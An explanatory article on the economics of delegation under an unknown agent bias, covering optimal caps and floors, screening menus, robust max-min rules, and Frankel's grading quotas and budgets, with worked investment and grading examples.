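# Limiting an agent's choices when its preferences are unknown

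## The delegation problem and what it means not to know the agent

In economics, the delegation problem is how much freedom a person should give a better-informed decision-maker whose preferences differ from her own. The *principal* sets the rules and bears the consequences, while the *agent* knows the facts and chooses within the rules. A head office that lets a local manager decide how much to invest is a principal, and so is a school that lets a teacher assign grades.

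Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Most of the literature built on his model assumes that the principal knows exactly how the agent's preferences differ from hers. A smaller and mostly newer body of work drops that assumption and often arrives at different rules.

### Why the principal restricts choices

The agent observes a fact that determines which action is best, such as the true quality of an investment. Economists call this fact the *state*. Both parties usually want higher actions in higher states, which is why the agent's knowledge is useful to the principal. But in any given state the agent may want a different action than the principal does, and that difference is the agent's *bias*. If the principal lets the agent choose freely, the action responds to the state but differs from the one she wants by the full bias. She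 can remove the bias by dictating the action, but then she makes no use of what the agent knows.

The principal cannot solve this problem with payments that depend on the action. Law or custom often rules them out, and not knowing the agent's preferences would undermine them anyway. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, points out that a bonus is of little use to a principal who does not know how the agent trades money against the action. A righteous teacher would ignore the bonus and do right by the students, while an apathetic one would give whatever grades earned the largest bonus.

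The principal's remaining tool is to limit the agent's choices. Before the agent acts, she commits to a *delegation set*, the actions from which the agent may choose, and she accepts whatever it picks. *Discretion* is how much choice this set leaves the agent. In the standard model the agent cannot opt out, but *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) relaxes this assumption by giving the agent outside options.

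A principal who asks the agent to report the state, and promises a particular action for each report, does no better than one who lets the agent choose from a set of actions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) therefore reduces the principal's problem to choosing that set. The agent will find the promised action it likes best and send whichever report produces it, so only the set of attainable actions matters, and the principal may as well let the agent choose from it directly.

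The principal benefits from the agent's information only because she has committed not to overrule its choice. Suppose everyone knows that the agent wants 0.2 more than she does, and the agent picks 0.7. She can now infer that the state is 0.5, and she would like to change the action to 0.5. But an agent that expected her to do this would not have picked 0.7. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that when the two disagree enough, introducing communication helps the decision-maker and leaves the informed party worse off.

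### The benchmark: a bias that everyone knows

Holmström's best-known example can be solved by hand. The state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action a to equal θ, and her loss is the squared distance (a − θ)², or *quadratic loss*. The agent wants a to equal θ + b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². The bias b is the same in every state, positive, and at most 1/2. Both parties know b, but only the agent sees θ.

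If the principal fixes the action herself, her best choice is 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 (about 0.083). If she leaves the agent entirely free, it always takes θ + b and she loses b². She therefore does better leaving the agent entirely free than fixing the action when b is below about 0.29.

A *cap*, the highest action allowed, does better than both. With a cap at c, the agent takes its favourite action θ + b in every state up to c − b, and the principal loses b² in each of those states. In higher states the agent takes c, and she loses (c − θ)². Adding up over all the states gives

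L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With that cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. A *floor*, the lowest action allowed, would not help, because an agent with an upward bias never wants an action below b.

If b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. In states up to 0.6, the agent takes 0.2 more than the principal wants, for a loss of 0.04. In states above 0.6, it takes 0.8, which is too high for her until the state reaches 0.8 and then too low, by 0.2 when the state is 1. Her expected loss is about 0.029, against 0.04 with no cap and 0.083 with the action fixed at 1/2.

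| Bias b | Best cap | Expected loss under the best cap | Expected loss with no cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

At b = 0.5 the cap has come down to 1/2, the agent takes 1/2 in every state, and delegation is worth nothing.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a more general condition. The best cap equals the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. In the uniform case, the cap binds in states above c − b. The average of those states is (1 + c − b)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b again. The condition also works when states are not equally likely.

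In this model, the principal gives a more biased agent less discretion, and if she could choose her agent, she would choose the least biased one. Ball and Gao found that when the agent has to spend effort to learn the state, the principal may instead prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. She motivates the agent to learn by forbidding the action it would take if it stayed ignorant, and forbidding that action harms her less when the agent is slightly biased.

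### When an interval is best, and when to leave a gap

*Interval delegation* means allowing every action between a floor and a cap. Holmström proved that an interval is the best delegation set in the uniform example. Melumad and Shibano showed that no other mechanism improves on it, and later authors showed that lotteries over actions do not help either, according to *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009).

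Holes in the interval harm the principal here. Suppose she forbids a stretch of actions of width g below the cap. An agent whose favourite action lies in the lower half of the hole chooses the bottom edge instead, and an agent whose favourite lies in the upper half chooses the top edge. With a uniform state, these shifts cancel out, so the action is still too high by b on average, but the extra scatter adds g²/12 to the principal's expected loss in the affected states.

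The cancellation fails if the states are not equally likely. If the density of the state, f, falls as the state rises, more of the affected cases lie in the lower half of the hole, so the agent drops towards what the principal wants more often than it jumps away. For a narrow hole, the added loss is roughly (g²/12)(1 + b·f′/f), where f′ is the slope of the density. The hole therefore reduces the principal's loss when the density falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. Ball and Gao's sufficient condition for an interval to be optimal is that the density does not fall faster than this rate, which is easier to satisfy when the bias is smaller.

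Alonso and Matouschek give a test that also covers biases that vary with the state. It uses what they call the backward bias. To calculate this for a given state, they start with the action the agent wants there, subtract the action the principal would want on average if she knew only that the state was no higher than this one, and multiply the difference by the probability of such states. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their result that the optimal set is an interval, possibly a single action, if the backward bias is strictly convex in the state, meaning that its slope keeps rising. With a constant bias, this condition reduces to the density threshold above. In plainer terms, Alonso and Matouschek found that intervals are optimal when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's.

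A gap in the permitted actions becomes attractive when the agent responds too little to the facts. Suppose a timid manager's favourite action moves only from 0.4 to 0.6 as the state goes from 0 to 1. If the principal gives him complete freedom, her expected loss is about 0.053, and no interval does better. If she allows only the actions 1/4 and 3/4, he has to reveal which side of 1/2 the state is on, picking 1/4 below it and 3/4 above, and her expected loss falls to about 0.021. Melumad and Shibano found that when the bias changes linearly with the state, an interval is best if the bias changes slowly, and a set of two actions is best if it changes fast enough.

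Other departures from Holmström's assumptions also produce gaps. Anesi and Seidmann kept his quadratic losses and constant bias but allowed only a finite number of equally likely states. When delegation is valuable in their model, the best set leaves out intermediate actions, although it converges to Holmström's interval as the number of states grows. Their example is a jury that may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. Judges rule out this compromise by instructing juries to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for the best set to be two intervals with a gap between them.

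### Four things the principal may not know

All of these results assume that the principal knows b, that it points upwards, how the agent chooses when its favourite action is unavailable, and how often each state occurs. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

Most obviously, she may not know the *size* of the bias. Suppose she sets the cap at 0.8 because she believes the bias is 0.2. If it is really 0.4, her expected loss is 0.088, which is higher than if she had fixed the action at 1/2 without consulting the agent. With the right cap, 0.6, her expected loss would have been 0.075. If the agent is unbiased, the cap of 0.8 gives her an expected loss of about 0.003, while complete freedom would have given her none. Sometimes she knows at least an upper bound on the bias, a case that *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and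 colleagues, 2026) covers in an extension of its model.

If she is wrong about the *direction*, a cap may be useless. An agent that wants 0.2 less than she does never asks for more than 0.8, so the cap never binds and she loses 0.04 in every state. She needed a floor at 0.2 instead. But in the benchmark, not knowing the direction does no harm by itself. A principal who is sure that the size is 0.2 can impose both the floor and the cap, and she loses the same as if she had known the direction, because only one of the two limits constrains each kind of agent. She does worse if the size is uncertain too, because both limits constrain an agent with little or no bias. The direction can also change from state to state, as with Frankel's example of a teacher who fails too many students and also gives out too many A's.

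The agent's *ranking of second-best options* is easier to overlook. Under quadratic loss, an agent that cannot take its favourite action takes the nearest one allowed, but real agents may dread overshooting more than falling short. Suppose the favourite is 0.6 and the principal forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.7. The quadratic agent takes 0.7, and the agent that dreads overshooting takes 0.4. If she allowed everything up to 0.5, both would take 0.5. The principal can therefore set an interval without knowing this ranking, provided that the agent always prefers the closer of two actions on the same side of its favourite. She does need to know the ranking to design a set with gaps or rules that link many decisions together.

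Finally, she may not know *how likely each state is*. The best cap is 1 − b when the state is uniformly distributed. If low states are more common, with a density that falls linearly to zero at θ = 1, the best cap is 1 − 2b, so an agent with a bias of 0.2 should face a cap of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The example given by He and colleagues is a firm that enters a new market. Headquarters may know that the local manager likes big investments but have no basis for estimating how often they will be warranted there.

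These kinds of ignorance are hard to separate when the principal sees only the agent's choices. A lot of high choices may reflect a strong upward bias or a run of high states.

### Three ways to choose a rule without knowing

A principal who lacks some of this knowledge needs a *criterion*, a way of ranking rules whose results depend on what she does not know. The literature uses three criteria.

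Under the *Bayesian criterion*, the principal has a *prior*, a probability distribution over whatever she does not know, and chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff under it. Holmström's benchmark already includes a prior over the state, and a principal who is unsure of the agent's bias can add a second prior over the bias.

Under the *max-min criterion*, the principal chooses the rule with the highest payoff in its worst case. The cases she considers possible form the *ambiguity set*, which differs from paper to paper. Frankel's principal has a prior over the states and takes the worst case over the agent's preferences only. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) takes the worst case over the distribution of states. The criterion has a separate history in active systems theory, which developed alongside mechanism design (the economic theory of rule-setting). According to *Mechanism Design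 and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the choice of permitted actions is called institutional control in that field, and the usual objective is the "guaranteed result".

Under *minimax regret*, which He and colleagues trace to Savage (1951) and Milnor (1954), the principal compares each rule with what she could have achieved if she had known more. Her regret is the shortfall, and she chooses the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret depends on how much more she is assumed to know, so any regret figure needs a stated benchmark. He and colleagues use a principal who sees the state and takes her ideal action. That principal's loss is zero, so regret equals the loss under the rule. One could also use a principal who knows the bias but not the state. When the cap is 0.8 and the bias turns out to be 0.4, expected regret is 0.088 under the first benchmark and about 0.013 under the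 second.

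## One investment decision by a manager of uncertain bias

A director at head office must decide how much a new regional manager may invest in a project. Only the manager will learn how good the project is before he invests. The director suspects he will want to invest more than she would, as managers who like running large divisions often do. She has never worked with him, so she does not know how much more.

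### A cap for a bias of unknown size

Suppose she has a prior over the manager's bias b, and the bias is unrelated to the project's quality. In the benchmark model, with a uniform state and quadratic losses, a short calculation then gives the best cap.

Take any cap c and raise it slightly. This makes no difference in states below c − b, where the manager already gets his favourite action. Between c − b and c, he invests the maximum and she would prefer less, so a higher cap harms her. Above c, she would prefer more than the maximum, so a higher cap helps her. Over all the states, the harm is proportional to b² and the benefit to (1 − c)². The harm grows with the square of the bias because a manager with twice the bias invests too much at the cap in twice as many states, and by twice as much on average. At the best cap the expected harm equals the benefit, which gives

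c = 1 − √E[b²],

where E[b²] is the mean of the squared bias. The formula holds as long as the cap is higher than every bias she considers possible.

If she knows the bias is 0.2, the formula gives the familiar cap of 0.8. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the mean squared bias is 0.08 and the best cap is about 0.717. The uncertainty alone lowers the cap, because the mean squared bias equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias.

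An unlikely but very biased manager can therefore account for most of the restriction. Suppose the bias is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 with probability 0.1. The best cap is about 0.79, but it would be 0.9 if she could rule out the larger bias. The larger bias contributes four fifths of the mean squared bias.

This effect is limited, because a manager whose bias exceeds the cap already invests the maximum in every state, and a larger bias would not change what he does. The general condition is therefore E[min(b, c)²] = (1 − c)², where any bias above the cap counts as equal to the cap. The best cap is thus never below 1/2, however extreme the possible biases. If nine managers in ten are unbiased and the tenth always invests as much as he can, the best cap is 0.76.

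### When the direction is unknown as well

The director may also be wrong that the manager wants to invest too much. He may be cautious and want to invest too little. Suppose she is sure that his favourite investment differs from hers by 0.2, but does not know in which direction.

She can then combine the cap of 0.8 with a floor of 0.2, because an ambitious manager never wants less than 0.2 and a cautious one never wants more than 0.8. Each is constrained only by the limit she would have set if she had known the direction of his bias, so no other rule can do better, and she does not need to know how likely each direction is. The same argument works for any known size of bias up to 1/2, where the floor and the cap meet.

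Uncertainty about the direction of the bias does make her worse off when she is also uncertain about its size. Suppose the manager is unbiased with probability 1/2 and otherwise has a bias of 0.4, upward or downward with equal chance. The best interval runs from about 0.231 to 0.769. The cap is looser than 0.717 because an ambitious manager is now only half as likely, but an unbiased manager is now constrained at both ends.

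These are the results of the calculations, with the loss she would expect if she could learn the bias before setting the limits:

| What she believes about the bias | Best limits | Expected loss | Expected loss if she learned the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 upward | Cap 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.2, direction unknown | Floor 0.2, cap 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0 or 0.4 upward, equally likely | Cap 0.717 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
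| 0 (probability 1/2), or 0.4 upward or downward (1/4 each) | Floor 0.231, cap 0.769 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

In the third row, a director who ignored the spread and kept the cap at 0.8 would lose about 0.045 instead of 0.044. Adjusting the cap for her uncertainty reduces her loss slightly, but learning her manager's bias would reduce it more.

### Letting the manager choose his own limits

The manager knows his own bias, and the director may be able to use that. She could offer several delegation sets and have him pick one before he learns how good the project is. If managers with different biases pick different sets, she can fit the limits to the bias without observing it. Economists call this *screening*. Regulators did something similar when they let the regional Bell telephone companies choose between earnings-sharing plans and price caps.

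Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, worked out when screening helps. Mark Armstrong had considered uncertain preferences in 1995 but, as Tanner notes, did not study the best screening menu. In Tanner's model, the state is uniformly distributed, and the bias can take any finite number of values, with any probabilities, but is never downward. Each party's loss is the distance between the action taken and the action that party wanted, raised to a power ℓ. Losses are quadratic if ℓ = 2 and equal to the distance if ℓ = 1. A higher ℓ makes large errors count for more relative to small ones, so the director's payoff is more *concave* and she is more averse to variation in the outcome.

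Tanner found that when ℓ is at least 2, the director should offer every manager the same set, with a single cap. The best cap, 0.717, is therefore also better than any menu of delegation sets. When ℓ is below 2 and every possible bias is below 1/2, the director does better by screening managers, and some of them get a set with a gap in it.

Intervals alone don't help the director screen managers. She wants the more biased manager to have the lower cap, but given a choice between two caps, he will take the higher one. Attaching a higher floor to the higher cap would not deter him, because a manager who wants large investments hardly minds a floor. Tanner proved that a single cap beats any such menu of intervals.

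A gap can solve this problem. Suppose losses equal the plain distance, and the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The best single set then runs from 0.2 to 0.7. A calculation based on Tanner's construction shows that the director can do slightly better with two sets:

- Any investment from 0.2 to 0.4, or exactly 0.7.
- Any investment from 0.4 to 0.67.

The manager with a bias of 0.4 never wants to invest less than 0.4, so low investments are worthless to him, and he accepts the lower cap of 0.67 to get the intermediate ones. The manager with a bias of 0.2 accepts the gap because he values being able to invest little in a poor project. The gap lowers his investment as often as it raises it, and when losses equal the plain distance, these changes cancel out for the director. She gains because the more biased manager now has a lower cap.

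Oddly, the less biased manager picks the set with the more extreme options. Tanner suggests that such a choice could reveal that a legislative committee is less ideological. But in this example the director's expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.205 to 0.204.

### Why concavity decides between one cap and a menu

A gap is useful for screening if it deters the more biased manager more than it harms the director when the less biased manager uses the set. A narrow gap of width g causes a loss proportional to g raised to the power ℓ + 1 for any manager whose favourite decisions include those in the gap. The director's loss is proportional to g³ when ℓ is above 1 and the manager using the set has some bias. If ℓ is below 2, a narrow enough gap therefore deters the more biased manager much more than it harms the director.

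With quadratic losses the advantage disappears, because the gap adds g³/12 to her loss and the same amount to the manager's. Tanner shows that she can then fill the gap and lower the top of the set until the less biased manager is as well off as before. This makes her better off, and the more biased manager still prefers his own set. The argument also works for every ℓ above 2.

This result depends on the ban on payments. In Tanner's example with quadratic losses, the director can attach payments to the sets, and she often does better by offering different terms to different managers.

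Concavity is also the reason that a spread of possible biases tightens a single cap. For a general ℓ, the calculation behind the mean-squared-bias formula gives

c = 1 − (E[bˡ])^(1/ℓ),

where the small l stands for the same power ℓ. With plain-distance losses the best cap is 1 minus the average bias. A bias of 0 or 0.4 with equal chance then gives 0.8, the same as a known bias of 0.2. The cap falls to 0.717 with quadratic losses and to 0.664 when ℓ = 4. As ℓ grows further it approaches 0.6, the best cap for a manager whose bias is known to be 0.4.

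Tanner also proved that the best single set never grows when the possible biases shift upwards. An upward shift tightens the cap even when the loss is simply the size of the error, but a wider spread around the same average tightens it only if large errors count disproportionately.

### When the manager's second choice is unknown

Everything so far assumes that a manager who cannot make his favourite investment makes the nearest permitted one. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption. The principal knows how likely each state is and which action the agent likes best in each state, but not how he ranks the other actions. She considers possible any continuous ranking in which he likes actions less the further they are along any straight line from his favourite. She chooses the delegation set with the highest expected payoff under the worst such ranking (a max-min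 criterion).

With a single investment to decide, this leaves open only which option he prefers when one is too low for him and the other too high. If his favourite falls in a gap, he might choose either edge, so a director who uses the max-min criterion has to plan for the worse one.

If she fills the gap instead, he takes his favourite action, which lies between the two edges. Her payoff has a single peak, so this action is at least as good for her as the worse of the two edges. If his favourite lies outside the gap, filling it does not change his choice. Filling the gap therefore cannot reduce her worst-case payoff. Alonso and colleagues use this argument to show that some interval is always max-min optimal when there is one action to decide.

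A gap between the allowed investments can greatly increase the director's expected loss, even with the timid manager whose favourite investment rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. Allowing him only 1/4 and 3/4 cuts her expected loss from 0.053 to 0.021 if he always picks the nearest option. But his favourite always lies between those two options, so from what she knows, he might pick either one. In the worst case he picks 3/4 for the poor projects and 1/4 for the good ones, and her expected loss is 0.271.

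That worst case is implausible because it requires a manager who invests less after good news. But a much more ordinary manager, who fears investing too little far more than investing too much, would pick 3/4 in every state and leave her with an expected loss of 0.146. Alonso and colleagues also consider a principal who knows that better news makes the agent more favourable to higher actions. This rules out the first manager, and an interval is still max-min optimal as long as her own preferences are concave and respond to news in the same way.

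The best interval is the same as in Holmström's model. However he ranks the other options, a manager whose favourite is above the cap takes the cap, so a bias of 0.2 still calls for a cap of 0.8. Not knowing the manager's second choice removes the reason for gaps but doesn't change the outer limits. Some interval is still max-min optimal if the director knows only a range containing the manager's favourite, as when his bias is uncertain.

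He and his colleagues find that a gap helps a principal who faces a different kind of uncertainty. She knows the agent's bias and knows that he picks the nearest permitted action, but she does not know how likely each state is. The gap helps because she can predict what the agent will do when his preferred action falls in it.

### More discretion when there are several decisions

When the manager makes several decisions at once, uncertainty about his second choice can justify more discretion than the director would otherwise give. The analogue of an interval is then a *convex* set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Alonso and colleagues proved that a convex set is always max-min optimal here too.

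The simplest example has two decisions, such as how much to change investment in each of two product lines. The state θ is a point in a disk of radius 1 around the status quo. The manager wants to move to θ, while the director wants to move in the same direction but only a fraction λ of the distance. So they agree on the ratio of the two changes but not on their size.

If the director knows that the manager will pick the nearest permitted point, she should allow only a smaller disk, with a radius of at most λ. The disk should be larger when λ is larger. If she does not know how he ranks the alternatives, she should give him complete freedom when λ is above 1/2 and none when λ is below 1/2.

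The reason is that a limit on scale can distort the mix. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the state is (1, 0), so the manager wants all of the change to go to the first product line. The director wants (0.6, 0) and allows any point within 0.6 of the status quo. The manager cannot choose (1, 0) and, depending on how he ranks the allowed points, might choose (0.36, 0.48), which puts more than half of the change in the wrong product line. With quadratic losses, her loss is then 0.288, compared with 0.16 if she had left him free.

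The same calculation works for every state. If the permitted disk has radius r and the state lies at a distance ρ from the status quo, her worst-case quadratic loss is

λ²ρ² + (1 − 2λ) · min(r, ρ)².

Only the second term depends on the limit r. When λ is above 1/2, the term is negative and she wants r to be as large as possible. When λ is below 1/2, it is positive and she wants r to be zero. At exactly 1/2, r makes no difference. If she gives the manager complete freedom, she allows moves longer than λ, which she would not want in any state. She accepts them because preventing them might cause a worse distortion.

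An inflexible budget works badly for a similar reason. If the director fixes the total of the two investments and lets the manager divide it, the permitted points form a line. When his favourite point is not on that line, he could choose any point on it, depending on how he ranks the points. Alonso and colleagues find that when his favourites are spread over the whole disk, this rule is worse for her than not delegating.

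These results depend on how pessimistic the director is. The worst-case ranking can differ from state to state, always to her disadvantage, and she gives no weight to the possibility that a manager who cannot reach his preferred scale will still choose the right mix. If she has seen him respond sensibly to limits before, the smaller disk may be the better choice.

### Does closer alignment earn more discretion?

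In the benchmark, a less biased manager gets a higher cap. This is an instance of the *ally principle*, that an agent should have more discretion the more closely his preferences match the principal's. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) note in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that Holmström showed the principle holds under fairly general conditions when the principal restricts herself to intervals. It can fail otherwise. Anesi and Seidmann found that with a finite number of states, slightly reducing an intermediate bias does not always bring more discretion.

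Alonso and colleagues prove a narrower version of the principle. If the two parties agree on enough of the decisions, the principal should leave the agent free on all decisions, including the disputed ones. The reasoning is again that limiting the disputed decisions might distort the others, and the potential harm grows with the number of others. In their example with quadratic losses and states spread almost evenly, a little over 12 agreed decisions for every disputed one is enough. This is a sufficient condition, so complete freedom may also be best at lower ratios.

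Kartik and his co-authors describe a setting in which the ally principle is reversed. A proposer wants a policy of 1, whatever the circumstances. A vetoer can block any change, which leaves the policy at 0. The proposer does not know the vetoer's ideal policy, so he offers every policy from some threshold up to 1, and the vetoer picks one or rejects them all. Kartik and his co-authors found that the proposer should raise the threshold, and so allow less choice, when the vetoer's ideal is more likely to be close to 1.

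A calculation in their model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the proposer has quadratic losses. If the other party's ideal policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0, and the other party may choose any policy in that range. If the probability density of the ideal policy instead rises in proportion to its value, making close agreement more likely, the best threshold is 1/2.

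The results differ because the two principals grant discretion for different reasons. The director wants a different investment in each state and needs the manager's knowledge to get it, so she loses less by relying on that knowledge when the manager's bias is smaller. The proposer always wants the same policy, so he doesn't need the other party's knowledge to choose it. He offers a choice only to avoid a veto, and he doesn't need to offer as much choice when a veto is less likely. The director would be in the same position if she already knew how much she wanted to invest and the manager could refuse to carry out the project.

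Risk aversion also has opposite effects on the proposer and the director. The proposer's main risk is a veto, and Kartik and colleagues found that a more risk-averse proposer offers more choice. A director who is unsure of the manager's bias faces the risk that it is large, so she lowers the cap if she is more averse to large errors.

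## A teacher grading a class

A school asks a teacher to grade thirty students. She has read their work and the school has not, but the school does not know whether her standards are too generous, too harsh or wrong in some more complicated way. The director in the investment case could protect herself only by narrowing the range of choices, but the school can also make each student's grade depend on the other students' grades.

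Frankel studied this problem in *Aligned Delegation* (*American Economic Review*, 2014). His rules give the school the same expected result with every teacher it considers possible, so the school needs a prior only over how well the students have done.

### Why linking the grades helps

Suppose the teacher has only one student. In the benchmark model, the student's performance is the state and the grade is the action. If the teacher's bias could be any size, the school cannot use her knowledge, because a sufficiently generous teacher gives the highest permitted grade regardless of performance. The school does best to set the grade at 1/2 itself, which gives the benchmark loss of 1/12.

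With two students, the school can require one grade of 1/3 and one of 2/3, and let the teacher decide who gets which. Suppose the students' performances are 0.3 and 0.6, and the teacher would like to add 0.5 to both, giving 0.8 and 1.1. If she gives the better student the higher grade, her total quadratic loss is 0.406. If she does the opposite, it is 0.606. The difference is twice the gap between the grades times the gap between the performances, 2 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. Her bias does not affect this difference, so a harsh teacher and an unbiased one would make the same choice. The school knows no more about the teacher than before, but its expected loss falls from 1/12 to 1/18 per student.

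A generous teacher wants to raise both students' grades, but her generosity gives her no reason to favour one student over the other. The school has already fixed the two grades, so she can only choose who gets the higher one, and she and the school both want it to go to the student who did better. Frankel calls a rule *aligned delegation* if every possible agent acts under it as if it shared the principal's preferences. He notes that when there is only one decision, the only such rule gives the agent no say.

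### The theorem and its proof

Frankel's general rule fixes how many times the teacher must use each grade and leaves everything else to her. She may even assign a student a lottery over grades, as long as the expected number of each grade comes out right. His main theorem states when the best rule of this kind is max-min optimal over the possible teachers. It has two conditions:

- Once the school has fixed the distribution of grades, every possible teacher agrees with the school about who should get what.
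- The possible teachers include some with certain extreme preferences. Frankel calls this *richness*.

To see what the extreme preferences do, take a teacher who cares about her students' performance but also wants every grade to be close to λ, a level far above the top of the scale. Her loss from missing that level is (λ − a)²ⁿ for each grade a, where n is a large whole number. Multiplied out, this is

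λ²ⁿ − 2nλ²ⁿ⁻¹a + n(2n − 1)λ²ⁿ⁻²a² − …

If λ is large enough, each term matters far more than all the later ones. The teacher therefore starts by making the sum of the grades as high as the rule allows. Among the options with that sum, she picks those with the smallest sum of squares, which makes the grades as equal as possible. She then goes through the higher powers in the same way. Her concern for the students' performance is not multiplied by any power of λ, so it only breaks ties. As n grows, these priorities come to determine the whole distribution of grades.

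This teacher will give a strong class the same distribution of grades as a weak one, whatever rule the school sets. Suppose the school lets her give each pair of students either 1/3 and 2/3, meant for an ordinary pair, or 1/2 and 5/6, meant for a good pair. She always chooses the higher grades, so the school gains nothing from the option and gets grades that are too high on average.

The rest of the proof replaces an arbitrary rule with one that imposes the distribution of grades the extreme teacher would have produced under it. She can still give each student the same grade as before. But with the distribution fixed, she agrees with the school about which student should get which grade, so her choice is at least as good for the school as before. The original rule therefore guarantees the school no more than some fixed distribution does, and so no more than the best fixed distribution. The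 best fixed distribution gives the school the same expected payoff with every teacher, so it guarantees that payoff.

This guarantee leaves the school worse off when the teacher is reasonable. An unbiased teacher would grade perfectly if left alone, but under the rule with grades of 1/3 and 2/3 the school loses 1/18, or about 0.056, per student. The richness of the teacher's possible preferences matters here too. If the school knew that she shifted every grade up or down by the same amount, at most 0.2, it would lose at most 0.04 per student by leaving her free.

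### Ranking the students

The agreement the theorem requires is easiest to get when the teacher sees all the work before she grades any of it. It is then enough for her and the school to have *increasing differences*, meaning that raising a grade from B to A is worth at least as much to each of them when the work is better. Generous and harsh teachers satisfy this condition, and so do those who prefer extreme grades or want everyone near the middle. The condition excludes a teacher who would give the weakest students the highest grades to encourage them.

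If a teacher with increasing differences has given a better student a lower grade than a worse one, she can swap the two grades without making herself worse off. She can repeat this until the grades follow the order of the performances. The school therefore only needs her to rank the students, and it can assign a predetermined grade to each place. Frankel compares this to a strict curve on which the top 10% get an A and the next 15% an A-minus.

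The best grade for each place is the performance that the school expects from the student in that place. With N independent, uniformly distributed performances, the student in place j from the bottom should get j/(N + 1), so three students get 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The expected loss is 1/(6(N + 1)) per student. The school would lose 1/12 per student if it set the grades without the teacher and nothing if it saw the performances itself, so the ranking gives it (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the possible gain from delegation.

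With five students, the loss per student is 1/36, or about 0.028. That is slightly less than the 0.029 the director lost on a single investment when she knew her manager's bias was 0.2 and set the best cap. So a principal who knows nothing about the bias but can link enough decisions can do better than one who knows it exactly but has only one decision.

### Grading one student at a time

A teacher who examines students orally and announces each grade on the spot cannot rank them all before grading. The school can instead give her a list of grades and have her cross off the one she gives after each exam, which Frankel calls a *sequential quota*. This quota requires stronger assumptions about her preferences, because she has to compare the student in front of her with students she has not yet seen.

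In Frankel's example, one of two students must pass and the other must fail. Each is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. The school thinks middling students should fail, and the teacher thinks they should pass. If the first student is middling, the school would prefer to save the pass for the second, but the teacher awards it immediately. They agree that better work deserves a better grade, but disagree about whether to prefer a middling student to an unknown one.

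They do agree if both have quadratic losses, because both then compare the present student with the *expected* performance of those to come. Frankel's definition of quadratic losses is broader than the benchmark model's. The teacher may associate any level of performance with each grade, as long as higher grades go with higher levels, and her loss is the squared distance between that level and the student's actual performance. Her favourite grade can still rise with performance in almost any pattern.

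A sequential quota makes less use of her knowledge than a ranking. With two students, the best list of grades is 3/8 and 5/8. These are closer together than the ranking's 1/3 and 2/3 because the second student gets whatever grade is left, however well he does. The quota achieves 18.75% of the possible gain, compared with 33% for a ranking. With three students, the figures are 30.5% and 50%.

Quotas also work, whether the teacher grades students all at once or one at a time, if she shares the school's goals but privately prefers giving some grades over others, regardless of which students get them. For example, she may dread the complaints that follow every failing grade. If the school fixes the number of failing grades, it also fixes the amount of complaining she can expect, so avoiding complaints gives her no reason to spare one student rather than another.

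### A fixed average for three students

If the school knows more about the form of the bias, it can give the teacher more freedom than a ranking allows. Suppose it knows that she would add the same amount b to every grade, but does not know b's size or sign. Frankel shows that the school should then give her a *budget*, a fixed total that the grades must sum to. She could give any grades she liked as long as the class average was, say, 3.0.

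The reason is visible in her payoff from a single grade a for a student whose performance is θ:

−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − 2bθ − b².

The first term on the right is the school's own payoff, and the last two do not depend on the grade. The bias therefore affects her choice only through 2ba. Over the whole class, the 2ba terms add up to 2b times the sum of the grades, and the school has fixed that sum.

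Suppose three students have performances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the school requires the grades to sum to 1.5. With quadratic losses, the teacher adjusts each student's grade by the same amount.

| Teacher | Grades she would like | Change needed to reach 1.5 | Grades she gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.1 each | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Generous by 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | −0.3 each | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
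| Harsh by 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | +0.1 each | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |

All three teachers give the same grades. Each grade is 0.1 too low, because this class did better than the school expected, but the gaps between the students are exactly right. Grading the students by rank would have produced 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, making those gaps too small.

With N students, the error in every grade is the difference between the expected and the actual average performance of the class. If performances are independent and uniform, the variance of the class average is 1/(12N), which is therefore the school's expected loss per student. With a budget, the school gets (N − 1)/N of the possible gain. This assumes that the scale is long enough for the teacher to give any grade she wants. With four students, one of whom scores 1 and the others 0, she would give the best student 1.25. A shorter scale would reduce the school's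 gain, but the teacher's bias would still cancel out.

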